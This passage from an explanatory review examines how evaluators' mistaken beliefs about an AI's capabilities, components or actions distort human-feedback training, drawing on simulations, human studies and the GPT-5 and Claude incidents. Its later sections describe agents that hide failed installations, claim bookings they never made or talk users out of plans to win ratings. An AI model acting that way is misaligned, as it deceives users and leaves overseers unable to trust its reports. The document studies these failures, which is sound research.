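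The bound holds because the advantages of the actions any policy takes in a given situation average zero, so the action that looks best there has a perceived advantage of at least 0. Its advantage under the ideal belief is at most δ lower, so each choice loses at most δ. With future losses discounted by γ, the total loss is at most δ × (1 + γ + γ² + …), which equals δ/(1 − γ).

The proof assumes that evaluators compare single actions and always choose the one with the higher perceived advantage. It also assumes a *tabular* policy, which stores a separate choice for each situation and so can match the evaluator's preferred action in every one. RLHF for language models doesn't meet these conditions, because evaluators often disagree and a neural network usually can't change its behaviour in one situation without affecting others.

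Even where the assumptions hold, the actual loss is often far below the bound. The evaluator who expects an 80% success rate thinks the ramp has an advantage of −0.6, because they imagine a robot that would take the steps. Under the ideal belief for a robot that can succeed only 40% of the time, the ramp has an advantage of 0. The belief error is therefore at least 0.6, and with γ = 0.99 the bound is at least 60 points. Choosing the steps loses only 0.2 points each time. If the robot meets steps in one decision in a hundred and chooses well otherwise, its total discounted loss is about 0.2 × 0.01 × 100 = 0.2 points.

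Most of that gap arises because the bound treats the largest error as if it happened at every step. Dandekar and colleagues also give a version that weights errors by how often the policy visits each situation, and another that allows for noisy preferences. The simple bound guarantees that a small enough error can't do much damage, but a large δ doesn't mean the damage will be large.

### A simulated test on a grid

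Dandekar and colleagues tested their theory with simulated evaluators on a 7 × 7 grid. They varied the noise in the agent's actions and how much noise the evaluator believed there was. It was often a poor choice to assume a perfect agent. A belief that matched the agent's real noise level generally produced the best policy, but at a noise level of 0.1, a mismatched belief did better.

That exception is consistent with the bound, which guarantees good results from the ideal belief under its assumptions but doesn't rule out equal or better results from other beliefs. In the delivery example, any expected success rate below 50% gives the same ranking as the true rate of 40%. Small differences between simulated training runs could then determine which belief gives better results.

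An evaluator with a mistaken belief can even teach the right behaviour faster when preferences are noisy. According to the choice formula, an evaluator who correctly expects a 40% success rate chooses the ramp 55% of the time. A pessimist who expects 10% values the steps at −0.8 and chooses the ramp 69% of the time. Both teach the robot to take the ramp, but the accurate evaluator would need about 17 times as many comparisons to establish the majority equally clearly. This may or may not explain the result at 0.1. The pessimist's advantage also depends on the robot's actual success rate, because the same person would wrongly send a robot that succeeds 60% of the time to the ramp.

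The evaluators in this experiment followed a formula, so the experiment shows how beliefs about an AI's capabilities can affect training if people's preferences depend on those beliefs. Testing whether they do would require experiments with people.

### The driving study

Dandekar and colleagues recruited 259 people for a study of preferences about self-driving cars. One group first watched a video of safe driving, another a video of unsafe driving, and a third no video. The researchers then compared the groups' preferences, using data from 46 people in each group.

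People who had seen safe driving had different preferences from people who had seen unsafe driving (p = 0.015). The effect size, Cliff's delta, was 0.31. If there were no ties, this would mean that a randomly chosen person from the higher-scoring group would score higher than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 66% of the time.

Neither video group differed significantly from the group that saw no video, so it is unclear whether the safe video raised people's opinion of the car, the unsafe video lowered it, or both. If the people who saw no video fell halfway between the other two groups, a study with groups this small would usually miss either difference.

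A more serious weakness is that the researchers analysed only answers that participants gave with extreme confidence. The videos may have changed participants' confidence as well as their preferences. If so, the filter could have kept different kinds of people in each group, and the comparison would no longer be fully random. The study is good evidence that a short video can shift some confident preferences, but it probably doesn't reliably estimate the effect on ordinary feedback, which includes many hesitant answers.

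### The slippery-ground trial

The driving study changed what people believed about the driver, while Shaheen and colleagues' trial with 211 participants changed what people believed about the ground. Both beliefs affect what an evaluator expects an action to achieve, but beliefs about the ground concern the dynamics rather than the AI's skill.

Participants helped plan routes for Elfie, a cartoon elf trying to reach a cookie on a map full of holes. The researchers worked out the best routes for stable and slippery ground. Elfie lost 1 point for each step, gained 10 for reaching the cookie, and lost 100 for falling into a hole. On slippery ground, Elfie had a one-in-three chance of slipping into a hole from any square next to it. Passing through one such square therefore meant losing about 33 points on average, before discounting, so even a long detour was worthwhile. On stable ground, a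 detour only added steps.

The researchers randomly assigned people to maps with pictures of either grass or ice. As a baseline, participants rated the chance of slipping on two routes and drew some routes of their own. They then read a randomly assigned text that described the ground as either stable or slippery.

After rating the risk again, the participants gave feedback in three ways. They chose between two routes, dragged points on a planned route to correct it, and placed obstacles that interrupted a plan and forced Elfie to find another way. The researchers scored each type of feedback by how closely it matched the best routes for slippery ground rather than stable ground.

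They then used *mediation analysis* to estimate how much of the text's effect passed through people's beliefs about the risk. Among people who saw grass, the text about stable ground lowered the risk rating by 1.33 standard deviations. Each standard deviation in the rating was associated with a shift of 0.45 standard deviations in the feedback. Multiplying these two estimates gives an indirect effect of about −0.59, where the minus sign means a shift towards the stable-ground routes.

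| Pictures on the map | Effect through the risk rating (95% interval) | Remaining direct effect |
|---|---|---|
| Grass | −0.59 (−0.92 to −0.29) | −0.48 |
| Ice | −0.33 (−0.55 to −0.15) | −0.66 |

The average indirect effect across the two sets of pictures was −0.46, with an interval from −0.65 to −0.28. The effect looked larger with grass, but the difference was not statistically significant. In total, the text shifted feedback by about one standard deviation in both cases. The risk rating accounted for a little over half of that shift with grass and about a third with ice.

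The direct effect is the part of the shift that the risk rating doesn't explain. Some of it may still be due to beliefs, because one five-point rating is a crude measure of what someone thinks about the ground. Some may also be due to obedience. Shaheen and colleagues tried to avoid this by describing the ground rather than telling people which route to choose, but the slippery-ground text began with "BE CAREFUL!" and the other began with "Relax". A participant could respond to those words without forming a precise belief about the odds of slipping.

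The evidence that the text changed people's feedback is stronger than the evidence for how much of that change came through their risk ratings. The researchers randomised the text, so the overall shift in feedback is hard to explain any other way, but they couldn't randomise the risk ratings. Cautious people might both rate the risk higher and prefer longer routes, which would make the ratings look more influential than they are. The baseline measures reduce this problem but may not remove it.

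The trial found no significant difference between the three types of feedback. This suggests that a developer can't avoid the problem just by asking for corrections instead of comparisons, although a larger trial might find some difference. The participants were also mostly undergraduates at one university, and the two descriptions of the ground were much starker than most real misunderstandings.

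Participants never saw Elfie carry out a plan. Shaheen and colleagues designed the trial this way so that people's beliefs would stay fixed while they gave feedback. In ordinary use, someone might watch a robot cross the supposedly dangerous ground and change their mind. But an evaluator who stops the robot at the edge every time will never see that it could have crossed safely. The trial shows that beliefs can shape feedback before people have seen results, but leaves open how quickly experience would correct those beliefs.

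No algorithm learned from the feedback in this trial either. Together, the trial and the simulations support the claims that people's beliefs change their feedback and that feedback which depends on beliefs can change what an AI learns. A single experiment that trained a policy on feedback from real people with mistaken beliefs would be stronger evidence.

### Language models

Chatbots face a similar choice between a safe option and a gamble when an evaluator can't check their answers. If someone asks about an obscure point of medieval tax law, the chatbot can give a confident answer or admit that it isn't sure. Even an evaluator who has nothing against honesty may reward confident answers that do more harm than good if they overestimate what the chatbot knows.

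People's expectations of language models seem to go wrong in predictable ways. For *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 19,000 examples, across 79 tasks, of how people generalise from a model's success or failure on one question to its chances on another. They could predict these generalisations with standard language-processing methods. They also found that when mistakes have serious consequences, a more capable model can do worse on the questions people choose to give it, because people misjudge what it is good at. The study examined how people decide when to use a model, not how they give feedback for training, but evaluators may well share the same wrong expectations.

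No published experiment appears to have trained a language model on feedback from people whose beliefs about its capabilities the researchers had deliberately changed. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) come fairly close in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, which tests how such beliefs affect users' ratings. They gave each of 162 people one of six GPT or Claude models and a web page describing a model from the same family. A third of the participants read an accurate description, and the rest read about a stronger or weaker model than the one they used. Each person then worked with the model to recreate an image, write a message to an employer and invent funny phrases to fit sets of initials.

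Before using the model, people who had read an inflated description of it rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.79 among those who had read an unflattering one. After the three tasks, the gap between the groups had narrowed but not closed. The quality of the finished work depended on which model people had actually used, and the description had no detectable effect on it.

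How well people did on the tasks also did not predict how their impressions of the model changed. Whether the model had met their expectations predicted this much better. This fits the belief-based formula, in which the evaluator compares an action with what they expected from the AI, so raising expectations can lower the score of the same answer. But this evidence is limited because GPT-5 graded the work, and its grades correlated only modestly with those of human raters. Such a noisy measure could hide a real link between quality and impressions.

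These results matter more for comparing models than for training one, because a bonus that a famous name adds to every answer cancels out in training. The expected value of the situation also cancels out in the belief-based formula when both answers start from the same prompt. An inflated reputation could still do harm if it made people trust confident claims more but didn't make them like admissions of ignorance more. Morabito and colleagues measured overall impressions, so their study doesn't test this.

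The descriptions did change how people worked with the models. In the task with the initials, people who expected a strong model sent more messages, wrote shorter ones, and submitted phrases closer to the model's wording. If developers collected feedback from these conversations, users' beliefs would influence which requests appeared in the training data as well as how people rated the responses. The effect was largest in this task, perhaps because it had no correct answer. But everyone did this task last, so the difference might also have grown with time.

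Describing a product as AI-supported doesn't always change how people judge it after using it. *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026) reports an experiment in which people used a computer mouse that supposedly had AI support. The claim raised their expectations, but it didn't improve their performance or their assessment of the mouse afterwards. This may be because people can see how well a mouse works every time they move it. By contrast, an evaluator has much less evidence of the quality of a chatbot's answer on medieval tax law.

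Developers also use language models to grade other models' answers, and a model's name can influence these grades too. *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025) had ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude judge one another's writing under true names, false names and no names. In one comparison, the score for Claude's writing fell from 60% under its own name to about 18% under Gemini's. Hiding the name may not be enough with human evaluators, because they can bring their expectations of AI to an anonymous answer.

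## Mistaken beliefs about which part of the system was responsible

An evaluator may know what a system can do and still not know which part of it produced a result. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, looked like a single chatbot. OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card* describes a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for harder ones, and a *router* that decides which of them should answer. Smaller versions of both models took over when a user reached a usage limit, so the same question could go to any of four models, all under the name GPT-5.

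When a robot drops a cup, its camera may have measured the distance incorrectly, its planning software may have chosen a bad grip, or a motor in its hand may be worn out. In every case, the owner sees only that the robot dropped the cup.

An evaluator's belief about which component failed can affect whether they click thumbs-down, even though the click doesn't specify a component. In the kettle example, a customer might excuse the chatbot if they suspect that the search tool found an old page, but not if they think the chatbot made up the price. Other feedback targets a component more directly. Someone might correct a robot's grip when the camera caused the error, or switch to a different language model when the problem was a search tool that both models use.

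### Two advisers in a naval game

In Parakh and Feigh's naval game, the player has five aircraft and decides once a minute how many to send to attack the enemy's carrier and how many to defend their own. An attack adviser and a defence adviser each recommend a number. Players can follow the score on screen, but they see the final result only when the game ends, after up to seven minutes. By then, they have made several decisions that affect one another, so it is hard to tell which ones mattered.

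The researchers analysed the 26 of 30 participants who had usable data. Each played two practice games and then six test games. Players scored best when they launched their defenders late and gradually, while the timing of attacks had less effect. The defence adviser recommended launching defenders immediately and in batches, so players had the most to gain from overriding that advice.

After bad results, players tended to leave their defence much as it was and delay their attacks, although the attack adviser recommended attacking early. Parakh and Feigh report a significant link between the previous result and changes in attack timing in games where the player kept the same defensive strategy (χ²(1) = 9.18, p = 0.002). The link remained when they included games with small changes in defence (χ²(1) = 8.01, p = 0.005).

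Game results also affected how often players changed their overall strategy, and this effect depended on which strategy they had been using (χ²(3) = 11.85, p = 0.008). Players moved towards more cautious strategies after heavy losses than after big wins (Mann–Whitney U = 547, p = 0.043). This difference was not significant when the researchers included narrower wins and losses (p = 0.135).

The finding about attack timing rests on little data. The published standard errors imply that the first analysis used only 27 pairs of consecutive games. In 13 of them the first game went badly, and the player had attacked early in 11 of those. The figures also imply that the model averaged two counts for each combination of timing and result. If those counts were the numbers of players who kept their timing and who changed it, the test measured how common each combination was, not how often players switched.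 Players may still have delayed their attacks after losing, but in that case the p-values would be poor evidence of it.

Parakh and Feigh inferred the misplaced blame from how people played. After each game they also asked players whether either adviser had given completely wrong advice, but they have not yet analysed the answers. A player who delays an attack might distrust the attack adviser, or might want to keep some aircraft in reserve. The researchers suggest that players took a loss as a sign of too little defence. They identified the best strategy from the games people played and did not prove that it was the best possible.

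The study measured changes of strategy, not feedback for training, but a simple calculation shows what training on such blame could do. Suppose the player wins 60% of games with a late defence and 40% with an early one, and the defence adviser recommends each half the time. Attack timing makes no difference. If both advisers score +1 for every win and −1 for every loss, their average scores are:

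Late defence: 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2

Early defence: 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2

Early or late attack: 0.5 − 0.5 = 0

The defence adviser learns to recommend a late defence, and the feedback gives the attack adviser no incentive to change. Now suppose the player blames the attack adviser for every loss that follows an early attack and attributes all other losses to bad luck, scoring them 0. Both advisers still get +1 for each win.

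Late defence: 0.6

Early defence: 0.4

Late attack: 0.5

Early attack: 0.5 − 0.5 = 0

The defence adviser learns more slowly because the difference it learns from has halved, from 0.4 to 0.2. The attack adviser learns to recommend late attacks, which win no more games than early ones. It would learn the same thing even if early attacks raised the chance of winning from 50% to 60%, because early attacks would score 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 and late ones would score 0.5.

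In this example, the wrong lesson came from excusing one piece of advice and not another. An evaluator who had no opinion about the cause and scored only the result would have taught both advisers correctly. Each adviser would have lost points for the other's mistakes, but those losses would only have added noise.

People may often blame a bad outcome on a single party. Parakh and Feigh cite a 2025 study by Brailsford, Vetere and Velloso in which people tended to divide responsibility for good outcomes but to hold one party, sometimes the person and sometimes the AI, responsible for bad ones.

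### Who gets the blame when a robot fails

Most experiments on blame and robots have examined how people divide blame between a robot and a human. In *Who Should I Blame?*, Kim and Hinds (2006) varied how autonomous a robot was and whether it explained its behaviour. People gave the robot more credit and blame when it was more autonomous, and gave less to themselves and the other participants. When the robot explained itself, people blamed the other participants less but did not blame the robot any less.

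Describing a robot as autonomous may be enough to produce this effect. In a study by Furlough, Stokes and Gillan, as summarised by NC State University, people usually blamed the robot for errors when they were told that it was autonomous and that a human was only monitoring it. A misleading product label could therefore distort feedback. If a company sells a delivery robot as autonomous but a remote operator steers it through difficult junctions, customers may rate the robot's software lower because of the operator's mistakes.

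People also blame robots for decisions that somebody else made. *Robots fighting wars could be blamed for mistakes on the battlefield* (University of Washington, 2012) describes an experiment in which researchers planned for a humanoid robot called Robovie to score a scavenger hunt wrongly and so deny each participant a $20 prize. Sixty-five percent of the participants said Robovie was at least partly to blame.

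Two robots can fail at the same task and receive different amounts of blame. For *When robots appear to have a mind* (2019), van der Woerdt and Haselager showed 63 people videos of a small humanoid robot failing at seven tasks. In one group's videos, the robot seemed unable to succeed. For example, a toy giraffe slipped from its hands on the way to a box. In the other group's videos, it seemed not to try. It gripped the giraffe properly and then threw it away. The giraffe missed the box either way, but people's reactions differed on scales from 1 to 5:

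| Average rating | Seemed unable | Seemed not to try | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control over its own behaviour | 2.12 | 2.80 | < 0.001 |
| Blame | 1.55 | 2.04 | 0.019 |
| Disappointment | 1.18 | 1.53 | 0.003 |

Blame was low in both groups. Van der Woerdt and Haselager tested ten reactions separately, including anger, pity and wanting to put the robot away, and found differences only in blame and disappointment. With ten tests, a difference like the one in blame could easily arise by chance. The difference in disappointment is more convincing, but throwing a toy is also more surprising than dropping it, and both differences disappeared when the researchers adjusted for how predictable people found the robot. People may have been reacting to the surprise rather than to an apparent lack of effort.

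If evaluators do judge robots by effort, they could easily reward the wrong thing. We usually forgive a person who tried and failed, but an evaluator who forgives the robot for dropping the giraffe withholds feedback that might well have trained it to grip better. If the throw came from a faulty sensor that gave the wrong position for the box, penalising the robot's choice of movement wouldn't repair the sensor.

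People could also blame a human for an AI's mistake. Suppose a partly automated car steers towards a barrier and gives its driver half a second to take over, which is too little time to react. An evaluator who thinks the driver should have prevented the crash may find no fault with the car. If a developer trains the car on that judgment, the training won't penalize it for steering towards the barrier or for alerting the driver too late.

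Laboratory studies cover only some of these situations. Meier, Wylie and Laham point out in *Who's to Blame?* that little is known about how people assign blame when a human and a machine act independently and both contribute to the harm. The robot experiments described here also measured blame but did not use it to train a robot. Someone might blame a robot in a questionnaire and still give sensible feedback when comparing two of its movements.

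### Finding the cause in a complete log

Developers usually have logs that evaluators never see, but even a complete log may not make the cause of a failure obvious. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems, in which several AI agents take turns working on a task. One agent might browse the web, another might read files, and a third might coordinate them.

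The researchers looked for the *decisive error*, the mistake whose correction would have saved the task. If Z is 1 when a run fails and 0 when it succeeds, agent i made a decisive error at step t if

Z(original run) = 1 and Z(run with agent i's action at step t corrected) = 0

If several mistakes meet this condition, the earliest one counts as the cause.

In the kettle example, the customer would have avoided the problem if the search tool had chosen a better page or if the language model had noticed the date of the page it was given. Under the definition, the search tool was responsible because its error came first, which makes sense if the developer wants to know what to repair. But the language model's mistake also matters when the developer is training that model, because the model could learn to check dates.

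Three experts on AI agents spent 84 hours identifying the decisive errors, or about 27 minutes per failure. Users who click thumbs-down typically don't have that much time or a log of what the agents did. When an agent failed to find a fact online, the experts sometimes had to visit the websites themselves to check whether the fact was there. Each expert was unsure about 15% to 30% of their own answers, and they had to discuss some cases to resolve disagreements.

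Zhang and colleagues then gave the logs to GPT-4o and tried three ways of having it find the cause. It read the whole log at once, read one step at a time until it detected a mistake, or repeatedly chose which half of the log contained the mistake. These are the average accuracies across the two kinds of system in the data, with and without the correct answer to the task:

| Method | Right agent | Right step |
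|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| One step at a time | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Repeated halving | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |

Reading the whole log was the best way to find the right agent, but it was worse than guessing at finding the right step. Accuracy fell as logs grew longer, and on logs of 93 to 130 steps every method almost always failed to find the right step. The reasoning models o1 and DeepSeek R1 were not consistently better than GPT-4o. All three models are now old, and current ones would probably do better.

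The methods were more useful when their verdicts were combined across many failures. On logs from one carefully designed system, all three correctly found that the web-browsing agent caused the most failures. A developer could use that result to decide which component to improve, even though the individual verdicts would be too unreliable for training labels.

More recent methods try to separate an original error from the steps that pass it on. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) starts at the final failure and traces back which earlier steps supplied the information behind it. A language model marks where an error entered, where later steps carried it forward, and where an agent corrected it. The method also looks for loops in which agents keep repeating an action that isn't working. It then narrows the search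 to at most four steps and has a language model judge whether repairing each one would have made the task succeed.

On Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, this method improved on the best previous accuracy for finding the step by 3.45 percentage points for the hand-designed system and 4.40 points for the automatically generated ones. But the benchmark's correct answers are expert opinions. Nobody tested them by repairing each suspected step and running the system again, so a method could score well by sharing the experts' misconceptions.

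Planted errors avoid some of this uncertainty. *BLADE* (2026) tests its method on a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, which includes failures that researchers caused by inserting an error at a known point. For training, it would also help to know what the agent should have done instead. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses language models to propose a better action for each faulty step and explain what went wrong, and another model to grade the answers.

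### Complaints about GPT-5 and Claude

When GPT-5 came out, many users complained that it was worse than they had expected. The next day, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the "autoswitcher", or router, had broken for part of launch day, so that "GPT-5 seemed way dumber" (quoted in Willison, 2025). *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2025) reports that many users assumed GPT-5 was a single model, though many people also blamed the router. To someone who didn't know about the router, its failure would have looked like a weak model.

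The fault probably doesn't explain all the complaints. Axios, in *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025), also attributed the disappointment to grand promises by OpenAI's leaders. This fits Morabito and colleagues' finding that people's impressions of a model depend on whether it met their expectations.

OpenAI continuously trains the router on signals that include when users switch models, which responses they prefer, and measured correctness. Suppose a user got a poor answer from the fast model on launch day, while the router was down, and switched to the reasoning model by hand. If the record of that switch didn't mention the outage, a learning algorithm would treat the switch as evidence that the router had chosen badly. The router might then learn to send too many easy questions to the slower model. It is unclear whether OpenAI used the signals from that day.

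Users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude also noticed a real decline in the summer of 2025 without knowing its cause. The Decoder reports that by late August people were speculating that Anthropic was limiting Claude's performance or had quietly changed the model. In its incident report, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic attributed the poor answers to bugs and said it never deliberately lowers quality to cope with demand. One bug affected a small percentage of Claude Sonnet 4 requests from 5 August to 4 September, and another affected some Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5 requests from 26 August to 5 September.

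Anthropic eventually found three bugs in the infrastructure that runs its models, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). In the worst hour, they affected 16% of requests to Sonnet 4. The symptoms varied so much that the complaints didn't point to any single cause.

Complaints returned in the spring of 2026. Axios, in *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026), quoted a senior director at the chipmaker AMD who wrote that Claude had "regressed to the point it cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering". A week later, in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic traced the decline to three changes in products built around the model, including its programming tool, Claude Code:

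- On 4 March, it lowered the default amount of reasoning to make responses faster.
- On 26 March, it introduced a bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning once a session had been idle for more than an hour. This made Claude seem forgetful and repetitive.
- On 16 April, it added an instruction to keep responses short. Performance on one of its evaluations fell by 3%.

Developers who used the models directly through Anthropic's API were unaffected. "Claude" can mean either the model or the product, so users who said that Claude had got worse were right about the product, but those who concluded that Anthropic had damaged the model itself were mistaken.

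Anthropic says user reports helped it find the faults in both years, but neither of its two posts mentions training a model on those reports. Training the model on complaints about forgetfulness would have penalised it for losing reasoning that the software had deleted. The model might then have learned to repeat its reasoning in its visible messages, which would have helped only until someone fixed the bug.

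Anthropic's own staff had trouble finding the causes in 2026. The three changes affected different users at different times, so they looked like a broad but inconsistent decline. At first, staff struggled to distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback, and their internal tests didn't reproduce the problems. They needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause of the deleted reasoning. Afterwards, they asked two versions of Claude to review the code changes responsible. Given all the relevant code, Opus 4.7 found the bug, but the older Opus 4.6 did not.

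## Mistaken beliefs about what the AI did

An evaluator may understand a system well and still be wrong about what it did in a particular case. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI used human judgments of short video clips to train a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences*, the robot instead learned to hold its hand between the camera and the ball, so that it only appeared to grasp the ball. The evaluators saw the scene from one angle and couldn't easily judge depth. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the picture as depth cues.

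Suppose a real grasp is worth 1 point and anything else is worth 0. Evaluators who see the hand in front of the ball think there is a 90% chance that the robot is holding it, so they give a score of 0.9 whether or not it is. A robot that tries to grasp the ball, succeeds 70% of the time and otherwise visibly drops it will average 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63. A robot that only holds its hand in front of the ball will average 0.9. The evaluators want a real grasp and judge carefully, but their feedback trains the robot to hold its hand in front of the ball instead of trying to grasp it.

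### Scoring what seems to have happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, developed a general theory of this problem. The evaluator sees an observation o, such as a picture or a log file, instead of the full run. Several different runs could have produced the same observation, and B(run | o) is the probability the evaluator gives to each. If G(run) is the true return of a run, the evaluator scores the observation at its expected return:

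G_obs(o) = Σ B(run | o) × G(run)

This evaluator has clear goals, knows that part of the run is hidden and calculates the average correctly. Their choices include the randomness in the logistic choice formula, but the belief B is the only source of systematic error.

Standard RLHF assumes that the evaluator saw the whole run. Given unlimited comparisons, it will therefore learn G_obs instead of G, apart from a constant that doesn't affect training. It then looks for the policy with the highest average G_obs, which Lang and colleagues call J_obs. Evaluators would want the policy with the highest average true return, J.

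A run can look better or worse than it was:

Overestimation error = max(0, G_obs − G)

Underestimation error = max(0, G − G_obs)

In the robot example, a hand held in front of the ball has an overestimation error of 0.9, while a real grasp has an underestimation error of 0.1. If we average both errors over all the runs a policy produces, then

J_obs − J = average overestimation − average underestimation

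Lang and colleagues use these averages to define two ways training can fail. A policy shows *deceptive inflation*, compared with another policy, if evaluators overestimate it more and score it at least as highly. It shows *overjustification* if evaluators underestimate it less but its true return is lower. An overjustifying AI gives up something the evaluator values to make its good behaviour visible.

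### Hiding a failed installation

In one of the paper's examples, an AI agent installs software on a user's computer, and the evaluator sees only a log. The agent has installed the drivers for a graphics card, worth 1 point, and can now try to install CUDA, which lets other programs use the card for calculations. Success adds 10 points and failure subtracts 5.

The agent can also suppress error messages by adding a few characters to the command, so that a failed installation leaves no trace. The evaluator would rather know about a failure, so hiding one carries an extra penalty, which we can set at 5 points. A run with a visible failure is then worth 1 − 5 = −4, and a run with a hidden failure is worth 1 − 10 = −9.

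If the log shows only the drivers, the agent may have stopped there or may have hidden a failure. An evaluator who thinks there is a 20% chance of a hidden failure will score the log at 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 9 = −1, which is better than the −4 they give to an honest failure. An evaluator who puts the chance at 60% will score the same log at 0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 9 = −5, which is worse than an honest failure.

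The table shows the average results when CUDA installs successfully 60% of the time and the evaluator has 20% suspicion, and when it installs successfully 20% of the time and the evaluator has 60% suspicion.

| Policy | True return, 60% success | Score, 20% suspicion | True return, 20% success | Score, 60% suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after the drivers | 1 | −1 | 1 | −5 |
| Install and log errors | 5 | 5 | −1 | −1 |
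| Install and hide errors | 3 | 6.2 | −5 | −1.8 |

When installation usually works, the agent should install CUDA and log any errors. The trusting evaluator gives a higher score to hiding them, so training produces deceptive inflation. The two policies would score equally if the evaluator's suspicion were 50%, and any higher suspicion would prevent the inflation. At 60%, for example, hiding errors would score 4.6, below the 5 points for logging them.

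When installation rarely works, the agent should stop after the drivers. But the suspicious evaluator often mistakes stopping for a hidden failure and scores it at −5. The agent learns to attempt an installation that will probably fail, because the visible error proves that it isn't hiding a failure. This behavior, called overjustification, loses 2 points compared with stopping.

Less suspicion wouldn't fix this second case. At 20% suspicion, hiding errors would score 1.4, more than either alternative. Lang and colleagues show that no fixed level of suspicion would teach the agent to stop in this case, because hiding errors at worst produces the same log as stopping and sometimes produces a visible success.

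### When one of the two failures must occur

Lang and colleagues prove that if training on these scores picks a policy that isn't truly the best, that policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both compared with the best one. The theorem assumes that a given run always produces the same observation and that training finds the policy with the highest J_obs.

The proof uses the equation for J_obs − J, which equals the average overestimation minus the average underestimation. The policy that training picks has a J_obs at least as high as the best policy's but a lower J, so its J_obs − J is larger. It must therefore have higher average overestimation or lower average underestimation than the best policy.

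The theorem doesn't establish how often training picks the wrong policy or how much return is lost when it does. Seeing only part of a run isn't always harmful. Lang and colleagues also prove that J_obs equals J if the evaluator knows the AI's policy exactly, understands the environment and reasons correctly. For example, an evaluator who knew that the agent always tries to install CUDA and hides its failures would score every log without a CUDA message at −9. With a 60% success rate, the policy would then average 3, its true return.

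In the installation example, then, the evaluator is mistaken about how the agent tends to behave. An accurate belief can also become mistaken during training. One in five such logs may hide a failure at first, for example, but the proportion will rise as the agent learns to hide errors. An evaluator who still assumes 20% will then reward the new behaviour because it looks like the old behaviour. Lang and colleagues also study whether a model of the evaluator's beliefs could be used to correct the scores.

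### Credit for work the AI didn't do

An AI can get credit for a task without attempting it. In another of the paper's examples, an agent has installed the programming language Python and can install NumPy, a library for numerical calculations. The normal install command prints only errors, so a successful installation produces no message. Success earns 5 points and failure loses 1. If installation works 90% of the time, trying earns an average of 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 1 = 4.4 points, and doing nothing earns 0.

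Suppose the evaluator sees no error and thinks there is an 80% chance that the agent installed NumPy. They will score the log at 0.8 × 5 = 4. An agent that does nothing gets this score every time, while one that tries to install NumPy averages 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 1 = 3.5. The agent therefore learns not to install NumPy, without ever making a false statement.

A more doubtful evaluator undervalues work that the agent really did. If they think there is a 50% chance that NumPy is installed, they give a successful installation 2.5 points instead of 5. The agent could prove its success by printing a long report, which the evaluator dislikes enough to take off 1 point. Installing with the report averages 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 1 = 3.5 points, compared with 2.5 for doing nothing and 2.15 for installing silently, so the agent learns to print the report despite the evaluator's dislike of it.

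A chatbot can claim to have done work it didn't do. Suppose a user asks an assistant to book a restaurant table and sees only its final message. An honest assistant tries to book, succeeds 95% of the time and admits when it fails. A dishonest one never tries to book but always says it has. If users give +1 to a message confirming the booking and −1 to one reporting a failure, the honest assistant averages 0.9 and the dishonest one averages 1.

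Changing those scores won't help. If users distrusted confirmations so much that they scored them below failure reports, the assistant would learn to report a failure every time. Lang and colleagues give an abstract example with the same structure, in which no fixed way of scoring the observations leads to the best policy. Feedback can favour real bookings only if it depends on something besides the message, such as whether the restaurant has a table when the user arrives.

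### A booking assistant that couldn't book

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes a language model trained in a similar situation. A simulated user asks the assistant to book a flight, a hotel room, a restaurant table or event tickets. The assistant calls a booking tool, which always returns an error, but the user doesn't see the call or the error.

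The researchers prepared 12,800 of these conversations and started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. Another copy of the model played the user and rated the assistant's messages from 1 to 10. In each round, the top sixteenth of the conversations counted as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. The researchers trained the assistant on these labels, then repeated the process with the updated version.

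The simulated users tended to give low ratings when the assistant mentioned the error. Before training, its behaviour was almost entirely unproblematic. During training, it learned to claim that it had made the booking, or to make the user doubt the plan with questions such as "are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?" At other times it asked for more details, as if it had never called the tool.

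These users penalised the assistant for an outage it didn't control, and they couldn't see whether it had made a booking. Correcting only the first problem would probably not have been enough, because a user who forgives outages might score an honest error report 0 instead of −1 but would still give +1 to a false confirmation they believed.

Williams and colleagues then used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The filter stopped the assistant from learning to falsely claim that bookings had succeeded, but the assistant instead learned to talk users out of booking, which the filter often failed to recognise as harmful. Users can also discover a false confirmation more easily, because they will eventually find that they have no ticket. A user who gives up on a trip may never learn that the tool had failed.

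Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, also developed harmful behaviour across the experiments. Training often did not change the models' scores on standard tests for toxicity and *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. A developer who relied on those tests could easily have missed the false bookings.

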